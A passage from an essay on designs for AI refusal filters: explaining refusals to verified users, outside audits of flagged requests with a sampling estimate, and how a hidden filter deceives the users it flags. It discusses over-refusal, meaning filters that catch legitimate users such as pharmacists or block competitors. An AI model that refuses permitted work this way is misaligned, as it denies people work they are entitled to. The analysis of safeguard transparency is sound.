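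Explaining refusals to verified users would help the people who get the most false positives. But those users may post the reasons on a public forum, as Codex users did with their guesses. And a company that trusts a user enough to explain its filter might do better to answer their question instead. The refusals that remain for verified users will mostly concern the most dangerous material, where a precise reason is also most sensitive.

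An outside audit is the only one of these designs that addresses the worry about commercial motives, though it can't help anyone with a particular refusal. An auditor could read a random sample of flagged requests and check that a filter meant for biological weapons isn't also catching competitors. If she read 300 and found no mistakes, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all flagged requests were mistakes, because if 1% were mistakes, she would find none only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

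An auditor would find it as hard as the company's own reviewers do to tell whether a flagged user was a pharmacist or a poisoner. To do better, she could contact some of the flagged users and ask what they were working on. This would be a routine survey if the filter were visible, but if it were hidden, each message would reveal to a user that the company had deceived them. A company that wanted to keep its filter hidden would therefore have to forbid the most useful part of the audit.
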